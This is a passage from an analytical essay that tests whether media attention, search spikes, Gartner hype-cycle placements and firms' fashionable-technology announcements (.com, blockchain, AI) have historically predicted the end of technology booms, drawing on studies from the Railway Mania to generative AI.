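Gartner's analysts have made bolder claims elsewhere. According to a review, *A model for picking technology winners?*, Fenn and Mark Raskino claim in their book *Mastering the Hype Cycle* to offer managers a "proven way" to anticipate innovation in their industry. The Economist's estimates are hard to reconcile with that. If a company invested equally in every technology in the trough and got nothing from the six in ten that never recover, the other four would have to return an average of 1/0.4 = 2.5 times their cost for the company to break even. Gartner does not recommend buying everything, but a company that wants to be selective needs to know which technologies will recover, and the trough looks much the same for those that do and those that don't.

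### Generative AI on the charts

AI since 2022 is a useful case because Gartner published its placements on the cycle before anyone knew the outcome. On 16 August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT launched, Gartner (2023) put generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) on the Peak of Inflated Expectations. It projected that the technology would reach "transformational benefit" within two to five years, or between August 2025 and August 2028.

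The placement of generative AI fitted some of the 2003 markers. About 3.7 percent of American firms were using AI when the Census Bureau's survey began in September 2023, according to Slashdot's *AI Use At Large Companies Is In Decline, Census Bureau Says*. Consumers took it up faster, and Gartner wrote of the "viral adoption" of conversational agents. Generative AI had most of the signs of a fast-track technology on Linden and Fenn's lists: it was easy to use, had several strong vendors, and moved quickly from consumers to companies. It also had signs of a long fuse, including a science-fiction fascination and a need for new infrastructure and new ways of working. An analyst in 2023 could therefore have used the same document to predict a cycle of either two years or twenty.

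By 21 August 2024 generative AI was "over the Peak", in the words of a Gartner analyst, as businesses turned from excitement about the models to profitable uses. The Economist published its article the same week. Copies of the article differ: one says 5.1 percent of American companies were using AI and shares in Western AI firms had fallen 10 percent since July, while another gives 4.8 percent and 15 percent. Both usage figures are below the high of 5.4 percent earlier that year, which the first copy mentions.

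The dip was short. The Census figure for business use of AI was about 5.7 percent in December 2024, above the earlier high, and reached 9.2 percent in the second quarter of 2025. The Economist had thought "easy come, easy go" was a better guide than the hype cycle, though it did not forecast a collapse and allowed that AI might still revolutionise the world. Business use of AI nearly doubled over the following year.

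The fall in share prices within a year of Gartner's 2023 placement is harder to score, because it counts as a correction at a 10 percent threshold but not at a 50 percent one. The much larger sell-off of November 2026 came 39 months after the placement, too late to count within a 24-month window.

In August 2025 Gartner moved generative AI into the Trough of Disillusionment on its separate AI chart. BigDATAwire (2025) linked the move to stalled projects. Only 43 percent of organisations told Gartner that their data was ready for AI, and fewer than half had formal policies to track AI use. Companies were also disappointed with what they were getting for their money. Slashdot cites an MIT study in which the vast majority of corporate AI pilots produced no material benefit, and reports a moderate drop in AI use at large companies soon afterwards.

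In Linden and Fenn's scheme, however, fewer than 5 percent of potential users have adopted a technology when it is in the trough, and the Census figure had already passed 9 percent. The comparison is inexact because the survey covers all kinds of AI and American firms are only part of the target audience. Still, judged by adoption alone, generative AI would have been on the Slope of Enlightenment in the same month that Gartner placed it in the trough.

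Spending was even further from the 2003 description, in which vendors fail and investors can buy shares cheaply. Kitson (2026) reports in *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026* that Gartner expected worldwide spending to reach $2.7 trillion that year. That implies about $1.8 trillion in 2025, the year of the trough, and shows that a technology can be in Gartner's trough while the industry that supplies it booms. Much of the money goes on servers, chips and other infrastructure, so it does not prove that customers are getting good value, and some of it may rest on forecasts that are too high.

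Expectations about timing slipped without any clear failure. A news report reposted as JikGuard's *Gen AI disillusionment looms, according to Gartner's 2025 Hype Cycle report* put generative AI two to five years from the plateau, the same range projected two years earlier for "transformational benefit". The two milestones may not be quite the same, and the 2023 window stays open until August 2028. In May 2026 Gartner assessed 30 technologies on its generative AI chart and found none on the plateau, according to a report in The Register that Chi-gyu Hwang of Digital Today summarised.

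Confidence in AI's capabilities grew rather than correcting downward, even as disappointment over returns increased. In August 2024, Gartner's analyst said that current AI models "lack agency" and that agents able to carry out tasks on their own would develop gradually. A year later, Gartner (2025) named agents as one of the two fastest-advancing technologies on its AI chart and put them at the peak. By October 2026, Gartner (2026) reported that concerns about generative AI had shifted from what the models could do to whether applications were reliable and paid for themselves.

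AI agents also show how much a technology's apparent position depends on its label. Companies build agents with the same large language models that power generative AI, yet in 2025 Gartner placed agents at the peak and generative AI, the broader category, in the trough. A reader who followed only the term "generative AI" would have seen enthusiasm fading, when much of it had moved to the newer term "agents". Some enthusiasm for generative AI remained. In July 2026, a year after the trough placement, Gartner's *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026) quoted one of the company's analysts as saying that only the hype matched the unprecedented pace at which generative AI was evolving.

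Gartner's *The 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI* (2026), a podcast episode from May, still placed agents at the peak of the hype cycle. By October, 17 percent of organisations had deployed them, far more than the "almost no adoption" that marked the peak in 2003. Gartner also expects companies to cancel more than 40 percent of agent projects by the end of 2027. Unlike the placement at the peak, this forecast can be tested because it has a number and a deadline.

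## Press coverage, searches and prices in technology booms

Share prices allow a cleaner test than Gartner's charts, because researchers can measure attention from newspapers or search engines and the outcome from the market. Both are dated, so a study can show whether attention rose before, with or after prices. Most such studies cover individual shares over days or weeks. Only a few follow a whole boom, and the most detailed of these covers British railways in the 1840s.

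### Newspapers in the Railway Mania

Promoters launched more than 1,000 railway companies in Britain in 1844 and 1845. An index of railway shares doubled between mid-1843 and the summer of 1845, crashed that autumn, and ended the decade well below its 1843 level. In *The Role of the Media in a Bubble*, Campbell, Turner and Walker (2012) used this boom to test Shiller's theory that press stories about rising prices draw in more buyers.

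Newspapers had a good opportunity to inflate the railway boom, if press coverage can have that effect. No analysts covered railway shares, and companies seldom had to send accounts to their shareholders, so most investors relied on the press. The Railway Times, the best-selling specialist paper, had a strong financial incentive to keep the boom going because it received an estimated £14,000 a week in advertising from railway companies.

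Campbell and colleagues digitised every page of the Railway Times from 1843 to 1850, The Economist's front page, and its railway pages from their launch in January 1845. They also collected weekly prices for 591 railway shares and for 22 of the largest companies in other industries. They used software to count the words in each editorial and calculate the percentage that were positive. Because word counts can't separate reports of past events from predictions, they also read the articles from October 1843 to October 1847 and scored the two separately by hand.

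Press attention to the railways rose during the boom, fell during it, or peaked after the crash, depending on the paper and section measured. The average issue of the Railway Times grew from about 46,000 words in 1843 to 82,000 in 1845, but advertisements made up more than half of the 1845 total. Meanwhile, its editorials shrank from 10,700 words a week to 6,400. The Economist's railway coverage was heaviest in 1846, the year after the crash and too late to predict it.

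To find out which moved first, the researchers estimated an equation for R, the weekly return on railway shares:

R(t) = a + Σ [b(k)R(t−k) + c(k)M(t−k) + d(k)W(t−k) + e(k)P(t−k)] + error, summed over k = 1 to 4

Here M is the return on other shares, W is the number of words and P is the percentage of positive words, each over the previous four weeks. If positive coverage inflated prices, the e coefficients should be positive, and knowing the tone should improve a forecast that already uses past returns. Similar equations with coverage on the left test whether returns predicted coverage. The table gives the probability that a link at least as strong would appear by chance if no link existed. Researchers usually call a value below 0.05 significant.

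| Link tested | Railway Times | The Economist's railway pages |
|---|---|---|
| Returns predict tone | 0.006 | 0.110 |
| Tone predicts returns | 0.565 | 0.083 |
| Returns predict word count | 0.714 | 0.259 |
| Word count predicts returns | 0.043 | 0.010 |

In the Railway Times, the tone of coverage followed share prices. After a 10 percent rise in railway share prices, the percentage of positive words was about 0.8 percentage points higher two weeks later, against an average of 10.9 percent. There was no sign that tone affected returns. The four weekly coefficients for tone in the returns equation were 0.045, −0.051, 0.031 and 0.056, all smaller than their standard errors.

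The amount of coverage had some power to predict returns, which makes it harder to interpret. An extra 10,000 words of editorials in the Railway Times was followed by a return 0.5 percentage points higher the next week and 0.6 points higher two weeks after that. An extra 10,000 words in The Economist's railway pages was followed by a return 1.9 points lower two weeks later. (These figures are correct if the equation counts words in tens of thousands, which fits the published averages.) Because the effects have opposite signs, they are evidence against a general rule that more coverage raises prices. They are also small, since the Railway Times typically published only about 8,000 words of editorials a week.

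Campbell and colleagues suggest that longer issues simply contained more news, and that investors responded to it. Thin trading may have made the press look quicker than it was. In 56 percent of cases a share had no recorded price for the week, and the researchers assumed that its price had not changed, so the index could lag behind what investors already knew. In the hand-scored articles, favourable reports of past events may have lifted returns two weeks later, but favourable forecasts did not, which fits the idea that facts mattered more than opinions.

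Contemporaries blamed The Times for the crash, and the Railway Times devoted its leading article to the subject for nine weeks running. To test the accusation, Campbell and colleagues measured returns in the week after each editorial about railways. Railway shares rose by an average of 0.38 percent after editorials in The Times (39 weeks) and by the same amount after those on The Economist's front page (16 weeks). Both papers were generally critical, so their criticism didn't cause a fall each time. An average over eight years could still hide the effect of one decisive editorial in October 1845, but the researchers think this unlikely because the editorials that month mostly repeated arguments the papers had made for months while prices rose.

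In the last test, the researchers sorted shares each month by how many newspaper columns mentioned the company, then measured returns the following month. During the boom, heavily covered shares gained 3.2 percent a month and shares with no coverage gained 0.1 percent. The gap was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for company size, market movements, ease of trading and the ratio of face value to price. But the boom provided only 31 monthly observations, and the adjusted gap had a standard error of 1.9 percentage points a month. The test could therefore have missed an effect of two or three points a month, which would be very large over a two-year boom.

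*Media Coverage and the Cross-section of Stock Returns*, by Fang and Peress, found that in the modern American market, shares with no media coverage earned more than heavily covered ones, even after adjusting for risk. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the neglected railways were small local companies whose investors lived nearby and knew them well. These investors would not have demanded a higher return to make up for a lack of news.

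They attribute the crash itself to a poor harvest and a flood of new railway companies. In July 1845 the government abolished the board that had rationed railway charters, and promoters rushed to form companies. New lines would compete with existing ones and reduce their dividends. Dividends stayed high for about 18 months after share prices began to drop, then fell from 7 percent in 1847 to 3 percent in 1850. If this account is right, the most useful information in the Railway Times was in its advertisements, which showed how much competition was coming. But the advertisements surged only in the autumn of 1845, around the time of the crash.

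### The warning of April 1845

On 5 April 1845 The Economist warned that railway building would be "a severe drain on the available capital of the country". Investors paid for new shares in instalments, and the article predicted that many who had bought only to speculate would be unable to pay the later ones, and that the weaker projects would then stop for lack of money.

The crash began after the weekend of 18 October, more than six months after the April warning. With a 24-month window, the warning counts as a hit, and it came before the summer peak. A reader who sold at once would have missed the last months of the rise but avoided a much larger fall.

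The Economist's April critique was a reasoned argument about finance, however, not a media spike. The paper's railway section was only three months old, and it contained about 1,100 words in a typical week of 1845. The Economist was wary of railway speculation throughout the period, so readers could not tell from its disapproval when to sell. The Times first raised the alarm on 1 July, and The Economist published another long critique on 4 October, two weeks before the crash. Someone who remembered only the October article would credit The Economist with excellent timing, although it had made much the same case half a year earlier without being able to say when the boom would end.

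### Dot-com shares and Bitcoin

Bhattacharya, Galpin and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of the Media in the Internet IPO Bubble*, read 171,488 news items from 1996 to 2000. The items covered 458 listed internet firms and 458 matched firms in other industries, and the researchers classed each item as good, neutral or bad news. Coverage of the internet firms was more positive while share prices were soaring and more negative while they were collapsing, which makes tone a coincident indicator.

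From January 1997 to the market's peak on 24 March 2000, internet shares returned 1,646 percentage points more than non-internet shares. Media coverage could explain only 2.9 percent of that gap, or about 48 points, though that would normally be an impressive gain over three years.

Bitcoin seems to tell a different story. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The role of media coverage in bubble formation*, collected Google News reports about the cryptocurrency from January 2012 to October 2021. They measured each day's coverage against its recent level, where n is the number of reports:

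News = ln(1 + n) − median of ln(1 + n) over the previous 28 days

If 15 reports normally appear each day and 31 appear today, the measure is ln 32 − ln 16, or about 0.69. This is close to an attention spike as defined in the first section.

The researchers then separated "bubble" periods from ordinary ones with a statistical test for explosive growth. In simplified form, the test compares today's log price with β times yesterday's. If β is 1, the price moves randomly, and if β is above 1, its growth tends to accelerate. They repeated the test over many stretches of data and found several dozen bubble periods, some only a day long.

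During Bitcoin's bubble periods, a rise of one standard deviation in coverage was followed the next day by a return 1.88 percentage points higher. That is large even for Bitcoin, whose average return on bubble days was 1.78 percent. Negative stories had a positive effect too, so attention seems to have mattered more than content. Returns soon dipped below their normal level, and the effect died out within 10 to 20 days. Outside the bubble periods, coverage did not predict the next day's return.

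Prices also influenced coverage. In bubble periods, a one-standard-deviation rise in Bitcoin's return increased the next day's coverage by about 7 percent, or roughly one more article on a typical day with 17 articles. In ordinary periods, the increase was about 2 percent. Li and colleagues take this two-way link as support for Shiller's feedback theory.

In the same analysis of two other cryptocurrencies, Ethereum and Litecoin, total coverage again raised next-day returns only in bubble periods. This makes a fluke less likely, though prices of different cryptocurrencies often move together. A trader would have trouble using the result, because whether a day belongs to a bubble period depends partly on that day's closing price, which nobody knows when the news comes out.

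The Bitcoin and dot-com findings are compatible because they cover very different lengths of time. If a burst of coverage added 2 percent to a price on Monday and the gain was gone by the end of the month, a study of daily returns would find a strong effect, while a study of three years would find almost nothing. The railway study, which uses weekly prices, would catch only part of the movement.

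Bitcoin may also be more sensitive to publicity. It has no earnings or dividends by which to judge its price, and many of its early investors were amateurs who read free news online. Railway investors could compare share prices with dividends, and few of them were novices, according to other research by Campbell and Turner. In addition, the dot-com study and much of the railway study measured the tone of coverage, whereas the main Bitcoin result concerns the amount of coverage.

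None of the three studies measured how often a spike in coverage came before the end of a boom. Bitcoin would be a good test case because Li and colleagues count eight falls of roughly 70 percent between 2013 and 2021. A researcher could set a threshold for coverage in advance and fill in the scoring table from the first section, including the spikes that were not followed by such a fall.

### Searches, covers and a hype index

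*In Search of Attention* (Da, Engelberg and Gao, 2009; journal version 2011) measured attention to shares by counting Google searches for their ticker symbols, such as AAPL for Apple. A person who searches for a share is certainly paying attention to it, whereas an article can appear without anyone reading it. The paper compared each week's searches with the median of the previous eight weeks, for 3,606 American shares from January 2004 to June 2008.

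A one-standard-deviation increase in searches predicted a price rise of just over 0.3 percent in the following two weeks, almost all of which disappeared by the end of the year. The effect was stronger in smaller companies and in shares that individuals traded more, as Barber and Odean's theory of limited attention predicts.

Searches also tended to rise before news stories and extreme returns, perhaps because investors were anticipating an event. In that case, press coverage spikes after attention has already risen. Da and colleagues found a similar pattern in companies about to list on the stock market. Those with large increases in searches did 6 percent better on their first day of trading than those with smaller increases, and shares that had both a surge in searches and a large first-day gain tended to perform poorly later.

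Press coverage before a listing seems to work differently. *The Long-Run Role of the Media* found that companies with more coverage had higher long-term value, more analysts following them and more institutional investors. Perhaps journalists choose better companies, or their articles attract investors who stay. Either way, heavy press coverage of a new company is not a sign that its price will reverse, so a forecaster who adds searches and articles together may be combining signals with opposite meanings.

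Magazine covers are the weakest candidate for a leading indicator. As the first section described, Arnold, Earl and North found that flattering stories about companies usually came at the end of a good run. That could happen even if covers had no influence, because editors choose companies with exceptional recent results, some of which are due to luck, and luck tends not to repeat. The next year's results will look more ordinary with or without a cover. A study would have to compare these companies with others that did equally well but never appeared on a cover to show that covers add information.

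A newer measure is meant to separate hype from a company's importance. In *The Hype Index*, Cao, Wunkaew and Geman (2025) followed 101 large American companies over 326 trading days from December 2023 to April 2025. They divided each company's share of news articles by its share of the group's total market value, so a score of 1 means coverage is in proportion to size.

The results show that such a measure can be very misleading in a boom. Information technology accounted for about 19 percent of the news but scored only 0.52, the lowest of any sector, while real estate scored 3.12. The index divides share of the news by share of market value, so soaring share prices can lower the score even as coverage grows. If a company's share of market value doubles and its share of the news rises by half, its hype score falls by a quarter.

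A crash has the reverse effect. The scores of technology companies jumped in August 2024, when the market fell and Intel's shares dropped sharply. If Intel's share of market value halves while its share of the news stays the same, its score doubles, so the fall partly caused the jump that might seem to signal it.

Cao and colleagues conclude that unusual scores often precede large movements in prices or volatility, but they state that they did not directly calculate the link between changes in the index and later market movements. They mention that an earlier version of their method rated Nvidia as overhyped in November 2024, before its shares fell 42 percent to a low in April 2025. Without a count of the other companies the method rated as overhyped, readers cannot tell whether this success was due to skill or luck.

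The Economist's *How to spot a bubble*, written during a wobble in AI shares in November 2025, makes the boldest case for treating searches as a warning. It first rejects share valuations as a guide to timing because, between 1990 and 2024, high prices relative to the previous ten years' earnings were followed by poor returns over the next decade but had no correlation with returns over the next year. It then looks at Google searches for past manias, including Bitcoin, Dogecoin, GameStop, cannabis shares and Cathie Wood's ARKK fund. In every case the price fell considerably in the 12 months after searches peaked.

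This record looks perfect because The Economist chose only crazes that had already collapsed, which ruled out false alarms. The peak in searches is also visible only in hindsight, and for Bitcoin, GameStop, ARKK and one other craze it almost exactly coincided with the peak in prices. The Economist admits that the exercise is not rigorous and that searches for popular investments must often have spiked without a later fall.

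AI was one case whose outcome was still unknown. Searches for "AI stocks" peaked in mid-August 2025, but prices kept rising for weeks. By late November, a popular fund of AI shares had fallen 12 percent from its peak, which is a correction by the usual market definition but far from a crash. Searches for "AI bubble" peaked in early November, according to *Fewer bubble warnings mean greater danger* (Powell, 2026), so changing one word of the search term moves the supposed warning by almost three months.

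The studies differ widely in what they measured and how far anyone has tested them on new data.

| Source | Sample | Horizon | Size of effect | Test on other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues | 591 railway shares, 1843–50 | One to four weeks | None found for tone; small and inconsistent for word count | None; a shorter period within the sample gave consistent results |
| Bhattacharya and colleagues | 916 newly listed companies, 1996–2000 | Just over three years | 2.9 percent of the gap in returns | None; the study explains past returns |
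| Li and colleagues | Bitcoin, 2012–21 | One day | 1.88 percentage points, in bubble periods only | Two other cryptocurrencies |
| Da and colleagues | 3,606 American shares, 2004–08 | Two weeks, then a reversal within the year | Just over 0.3 percent | New listings from the same years |
| Cao and colleagues | 101 American companies, 2023–25 | None set | No forecast calculated | None |
| The Economist | At least eight past manias | 12 months | A considerable fall in every case | AI shares, which kept rising for weeks |

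### What newspapers print before a crash

The word "bubble" in press coverage might be a better warning than an increase in the number of articles. *Bubble Beliefs*, by Christian Stolborg and Robin Greenwood, examines this using American shares that soared and then crashed. The press rarely used the word, even during the crash, according to the abstract in Capital Spectator's *Research Review* (2025). Powell reports that the study covers 5,306 episodes over 43 years. Coverage grew as prices rose, but fewer than 10 percent of articles used words such as "bubble" or "overvalued".

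Yahoo is a typical case. Media attention to the company roughly doubled in the three months before its share price peaked, which fits the idea of a spike before a fall. But by the time the bubble burst, the share of articles that described Yahoo as a bubble had fallen to about half its level in 1997 and 1998, according to Klement in *If people talk about a bubble, it's unlikely to crash soon*. GameStop in 2021 was an exception, because reporters called it a bubble while its price was still rising.

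Powell and Klement both find bubble talk reassuring because it is so rare before a crash. The study's main sample can't support that inference, because it includes only shares that lost at least half their value within 24 months. If reporters use the word "bubble" just as rarely about shares that double and keep their gains, its absence doesn't help predict a crash.

Stolborg and Greenwood tested whether some signals could separate the run-ups that crashed from those that didn't. Powell reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in analysts' forecasts of long-term growth raised the probability of a crash from 67 to 75 percent. Because the base rate is already 67 percent, a media spike would be a useful warning only if a crash followed it more often than that.

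### From one share to a whole technology

A short-run reversal differs from the end of a boom. In a reversal, a rush of buyers pushes up a price, which then returns to roughly its earlier level. This can happen without anyone changing their mind about the technology. A boom ends when investors lower their estimates of what a whole industry will earn, or demand a higher return for owning its shares, and prices stay down for years.

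Reversals can happen many times within one boom. The Economist counts at least 12 falls of more than 10 percent in the Nasdaq during the five years before March 2000, or about one every five months. The index recovered each time and ended that period almost 12 times as high as it began. A forecaster who warned at random times of a 10 percent fall within six months would usually have been right, but would have been telling investors to leave a market that still had years to rise.

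The effects of attention on single shares are also too small and brief to add up to a boom. Da and colleagues found a price increase of 0.3 percent, nearly all of which reversed within a year. A price would need about 230 such increases in a row, without reversal, to double.

Some studies also compare shares only with each other. Fang and Peress found that companies the press neglected did better than heavily covered ones, but that could be true whether both groups rose or fell. If coverage of every AI company doubled, a ranking of the companies by coverage would not change.

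Measures of unusual attention have the opposite problem, since they stop registering attention that stays high. If searches for a share doubled and stayed at the new level, Da and colleagues' measure would jump, then return to zero after five weeks as its eight-week median caught up. The Bitcoin measure, which uses a 28-day median, would return to zero after 15 days. Public interest in AI has stayed high for years, so these measures would have shown nothing unusual for most of that time.

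Finally, these large samples shrink if each boom counts as one observation, as the first section recommended. Da and colleagues' 468,413 usable weekly readings all come from the same four and a half years in one country's stock market. The 591 railway shares give only one observation of when a technology boom ends, and the 458 internet companies give one more.

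## Share prices after firms announce a fashionable technology

Coverage and searches measure attention, which is one of the claim's two warning signs. The other is symbolic adoption. Listed companies offer the best data on it because they announce a new name or strategy on a known date, their shares trade before and after, and outsiders can later check whether they hired anyone or built anything.

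### How an event study works

An event study compares a share's return around an announcement with the return investors would have expected without it. Researchers first use earlier data, often a year of daily returns, to estimate how the share normally moves with the market:

expected return = α + β × (market return)

Here β is the share's sensitivity to the market, and α is its average return on days when the market's return is zero. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return, and the cumulative abnormal return is the sum of these over a chosen window. In this invented example, a company with α = 0 and β = 1.2 announces an AI strategy on day 0.

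| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.0% | +1.2% | +8.0% | +6.8% |
| 1 | −0.5% | −0.6% | +0.4% | +1.0% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | −3.0% | −3.0% |
| Sum | | | | +4.8% |

For windows of several months, researchers often compound the returns instead of adding them. The buy-and-hold abnormal return is the stock's compounded return minus the benchmark's, which in this example is (1.08 × 1.004 × 0.97) − (1.012 × 0.994 × 1), or 4.6 percent.

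The method is much more reliable over days than over months. Suppose a tiny company's share price typically moves 6 percent a day for reasons specific to the company. Over 250 trading days, those random movements typically add up to 6 × √250, or about 95 percent. Even an average over 95 such companies would have a standard error of nearly 10 percentage points, and more if their shares tend to move together. A jump of 74 percent in ten days is clearly larger than that noise, but a loss of 10 percent over the following year could easily be chance.

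### Adding ".com" and removing it

Companies named themselves after fashionable technologies long before the internet. In *Name changes as a bubble symptom*, Lamont describes American Music Guild, which sold phonograph records door to door and renamed itself Space-Tone during the electronics boom of 1959 to 1962. Its shares rose sevenfold within weeks of going on sale.

*A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001), the best-known study of the practice, examined 95 companies that added ".com" to their names in 1998 and 1999. It found an average cumulative abnormal return of 74 percent over the ten days around the announcement, and the gain was similar however much internet business a company had. Lamont points out that nearly all of these companies traded over the counter rather than on a major exchange. Such shares are thinly traded, so a few buyers can raise the price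 a lot.

*What's in a name.com?* (Lee, 2001) also found that prices and trading rose after companies added ".com" to their names, but the gains were significantly larger when the company announced other strategic investments at the same time. The two results are compatible if investors responded to a company's plans rather than its existing business.

Cooper and colleagues called the gain permanent because they found no downward drift after the announcement. But a company that renamed itself in early 1999 had another year of the boom ahead of it, so steady prices over the following months don't show that the gain outlasted the boom.

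Rau's *Name Changes* summarises a 2005 follow-up by some of the same researchers. After the crash of mid-2000, far fewer companies added ".com" to their names and many more removed it. Those that removed it earned an average cumulative abnormal return of 64 percent over the sixty days around the announcement. Some of them may have changed strategy along with the name, and returns over sixty days can be noisy. Still, investors rewarded companies for adding ".com" while it was popular and for removing it once it wasn't, and Rau concludes that managers time such changes to take advantage of this.

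When quantum computing became fashionable in late 2024, shares soared in several companies that had "quantum" in their names but no involvement in the technology. Defenders of market efficiency could argue that a new name carries real news about a company's plans, but Lamont cites these companies as evidence against this because they had announced nothing.

### Blockchain filings and Long Blockchain

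Blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind Bitcoin, gave researchers a second boom to study, with better information about which companies were serious. In *Riding the Mania of Blockchain* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), Stephanie Cheng, Gus De Franco, Haibo Jiang and Pengkai Lin describe how they searched Form 8-K filings, in which American companies report important events, from January 2009 to June 2018. They analysed the first blockchain filing by each of 82 companies.

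A company was classed as "Speculative" if its filing revealed no track record or significant commitment, and "Existing" if it did. Speculative companies tended to mention blockchain vaguely, in connection with future plans or new board members. Existing companies wrote about products, acquisitions or accepting payment in Bitcoin.

Shares of Speculative companies jumped, while those of Existing companies hardly moved, perhaps because investors already knew about their genuine projects. The jump appeared over a seven-day window and mostly reversed over the 30 days after the filing, according to the abstract of the journal version, *Riding the blockchain mania* (2019).

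Other studies agree that announcements raised prices, but not on how much or for how long. *I am a blockchain too* (Cahill and colleagues, 2020) examined 713 blockchain announcements worldwide and found an average abnormal return of about 5 percent on the day of the announcement. Returns were higher for speculative announcements, smaller companies, American companies, and announcements in late 2017 and early 2018. *Blockchain Speculation or Value Creation?* (Autore, Clarke and Jiang, 2021) looked at companies that invested in blockchain. Their shares rose by nearly 13 percent at first and fell back over the next three months, but the results differed strikingly depending on how credible the investment was.

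*How Much Is Blockchain Related News Worth?* (Ji and Jiang, 2023) seems to contradict the finding of a reversal, but both results could be true. The American companies in its sample gained an average of 81 percent in two days, and all of them still traded above the starting price a year later. Companies in mainland China and Hong Kong gained an average of 9 percent over two days, and many of them did fall back. A share that rises from $1 to $1.81 can then lose 40 percent and still cost $1.09, so a study could report a large reversal even though the share was still above its starting price.

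Long Island Iced Tea Corp. is the most famous case. The drinks maker was facing removal from the Nasdaq exchange, according to Intelligize's *Allbirds Does Some Sole Searching*. On 21 December 2017 it announced that it would become Long Blockchain Corp., although it did not yet have a blockchain partner. Its shares rose by almost 300 percent according to Lamont, and by more than 400 percent according to Intelligize. Part of the gap may come from confusing the rise with the new price, since a share that rises by 300 percent sells for 400 percent of its old price.

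The company never became a serious blockchain business. In February 2021 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) revoked the registration of the company's shares, and that July it charged three people with insider trading ahead of the announcement.

Bitcoin had peaked a few days before the renaming, so the renaming does not count as a warning under the scoring rule in the first section. Someone who took it as a warning and sold Bitcoin that day would still have avoided most of the fall that followed.

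### Talk about AI, and what companies then did

Few companies have renamed themselves after AI, but many talk about it. The best recent studies compare what managers say about AI with a separate measure of what their companies do. The returns for Li and Soto in the table are for a company one standard deviation above average on the measure of talk.

| Study | Companies | Measure of talk | Measure of substance | Abnormal return after talk |
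|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 721 American companies outside technology, 2016–24 | AI investment in managers' prepared remarks on earnings calls | Share of jobs that involve AI, from employees' résumés | +0.2% over three days, turning to −1.9% within a year |
| Soto | 4,589 American companies | Similarity between earnings calls and leading computer-science papers | Later capital spending | +0.24% in one day, gone after 60 to 90 days |
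| Wen and Guo | About 2,300 Chinese companies outside finance and IT, 2018–25 | AI keywords in company documents, with extra weight for exaggerated graphics | Patents, intangible assets and technical staff's pay | Gains at three to six months, losses at six to twelve |

Boyuan Li (2025), in *AI Washing*, calls the two sides "talk" and "walk". For each year, Li trained a language model on call transcripts to find the 100 terms closest in meaning to "AI". ChatGPT then read the passages that contained them and answered questions such as whether the company was investing in AI itself or buying it from others. Li's measure of talk is

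talk = 100 × Σ (closeness of term to "AI" × times used) ÷ total words in the transcript

and the measure of walk is the percentage of the company's jobs whose descriptions mention AI terms. Walk predicted how many AI patents a company later filed and how valuable they were, while talk did not.

Companies that talked more about AI hired more AI staff, but mainly because large, rich companies do more of both. When Li compared each company with its own past, talk about AI over the previous eight quarters did not predict hiring, although it had before 2019.

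In Li's later poster on *AI Washing*, AI hiring, unlike talk about AI, had no immediate effect on share prices, but a company one standard deviation above average in AI hiring earned an extra 9.3 percent over 12 months. The long-run result for talk is less certain because it changed between versions. In the 2025 draft, talk was still associated with positive returns a year later, and investors penalised only the companies that had talked without hiring. The results may differ because the draft measured talk about current AI investment, while the poster measured talk about future plans.

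Résumés are also an imperfect measure of whether a company uses AI, because it can use AI heavily by buying it from a supplier without hiring specialists. Li reduced this problem by removing passages about outsourced AI from the draft's measure of talk, but a company that planned to build a system and then bought one would still appear to talk about AI without using it.

Some managers seem to talk up AI when they stand to gain from a higher share price. Li found that companies mentioned AI much more on calls held in the week before they sold new shares, without hiring more AI staff. The market's positive response to this talk was about seven times as strong as usual. Chief executives whose wealth depended most on the share price also began to talk more about AI two quarters after ChatGPT's release, with no matching rise in hiring. *AI Salience in Conference Calls* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues,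 2025) found that when companies talked more prominently about AI, their shares rose in the short term but reversed in the long term. These companies also had more insider selling and performed worse later.

The evidence on technical talk is more favourable. Soto (2025), in *Research in Commotion*, scored each earnings call by how closely its language resembled that of the most-cited computer-science papers of the previous three years. Companies whose score rose sharply increased their capital spending faster for about a year, but their productivity did not improve. A simple count of the phrases "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" did not significantly help explain companies' valuations.

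The share-price gain after technical talk also faded within three months, even though real spending followed the talk. A reversal therefore does not prove that an announcement was empty, since investors may have overreacted to a genuine project.

Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, tried to detect exaggeration in pictures as well as words. An AI model compared the graphics in company documents with the text beside them. It scored the graphics near 0 if they showed something specific, such as a system's design or measured accuracy, and near 1 if they were stock images illustrating big claims. The score then increased the weight of the company's AI keywords.

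Wen and Guo classed a company as "washing" if its talk was in the top 30 percent for its industry and its investment stayed below the median for the next four quarters. About one observation in eight met this definition. Investors could not have used it at the time, because it depends on the company's investment over the following year. The investment measure also covers technology in general, so a company with a strong patent record and no AI would score well. The paper is also unclear about timing, because its hypothesis counts months from the disclosure, while its research design counts them from the date the press or a regulator first identifies the company as washing. A fall in the share price after that later date might be a reaction to the bad publicity.

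Despite these problems, the AI studies agree fairly well on how long investors overvalue talk. *Speculation in the Age of AI*, a conference paper that ranks companies by the gap between their AI talk and their AI efforts, also finds that, for the first three quarters, investors overvalue those whose talk exceeds their efforts. Share prices lost most of their gains from speculative blockchain filings within 30 days.

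### From one company to a whole sector

None of these results is a forecast of a sector's share prices. Li, like Fang and Peress, compares companies only with each other, in this case within the same industry and quarter. The results can therefore show that investors overpaid for the companies that talked about the technology, but not that they overpaid for the whole industry.

The companies with the most extreme price moves are also tiny. In April 2026 the shoe company Allbirds announced that it would become NewBird AI, and its shares rose 582 percent in a day, taking its market value from $22 million to $148 million. Nvidia was worth $4.8 trillion at the time. Lamont found 33 AI-themed name changes on major American exchanges since 2023. If each of those companies had been worth as much as Allbirds after its jump, their combined value would have been about 0.1 percent of Nvidia's.

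The investment bank William Blair blamed the jump in Allbirds' share price on hype, automated trading and the small number of shares available to buy, according to Axios' *With Allbirds AI pivot, a familiar strategy takes flight* (2026). Individual investors were already taking profits the next day.

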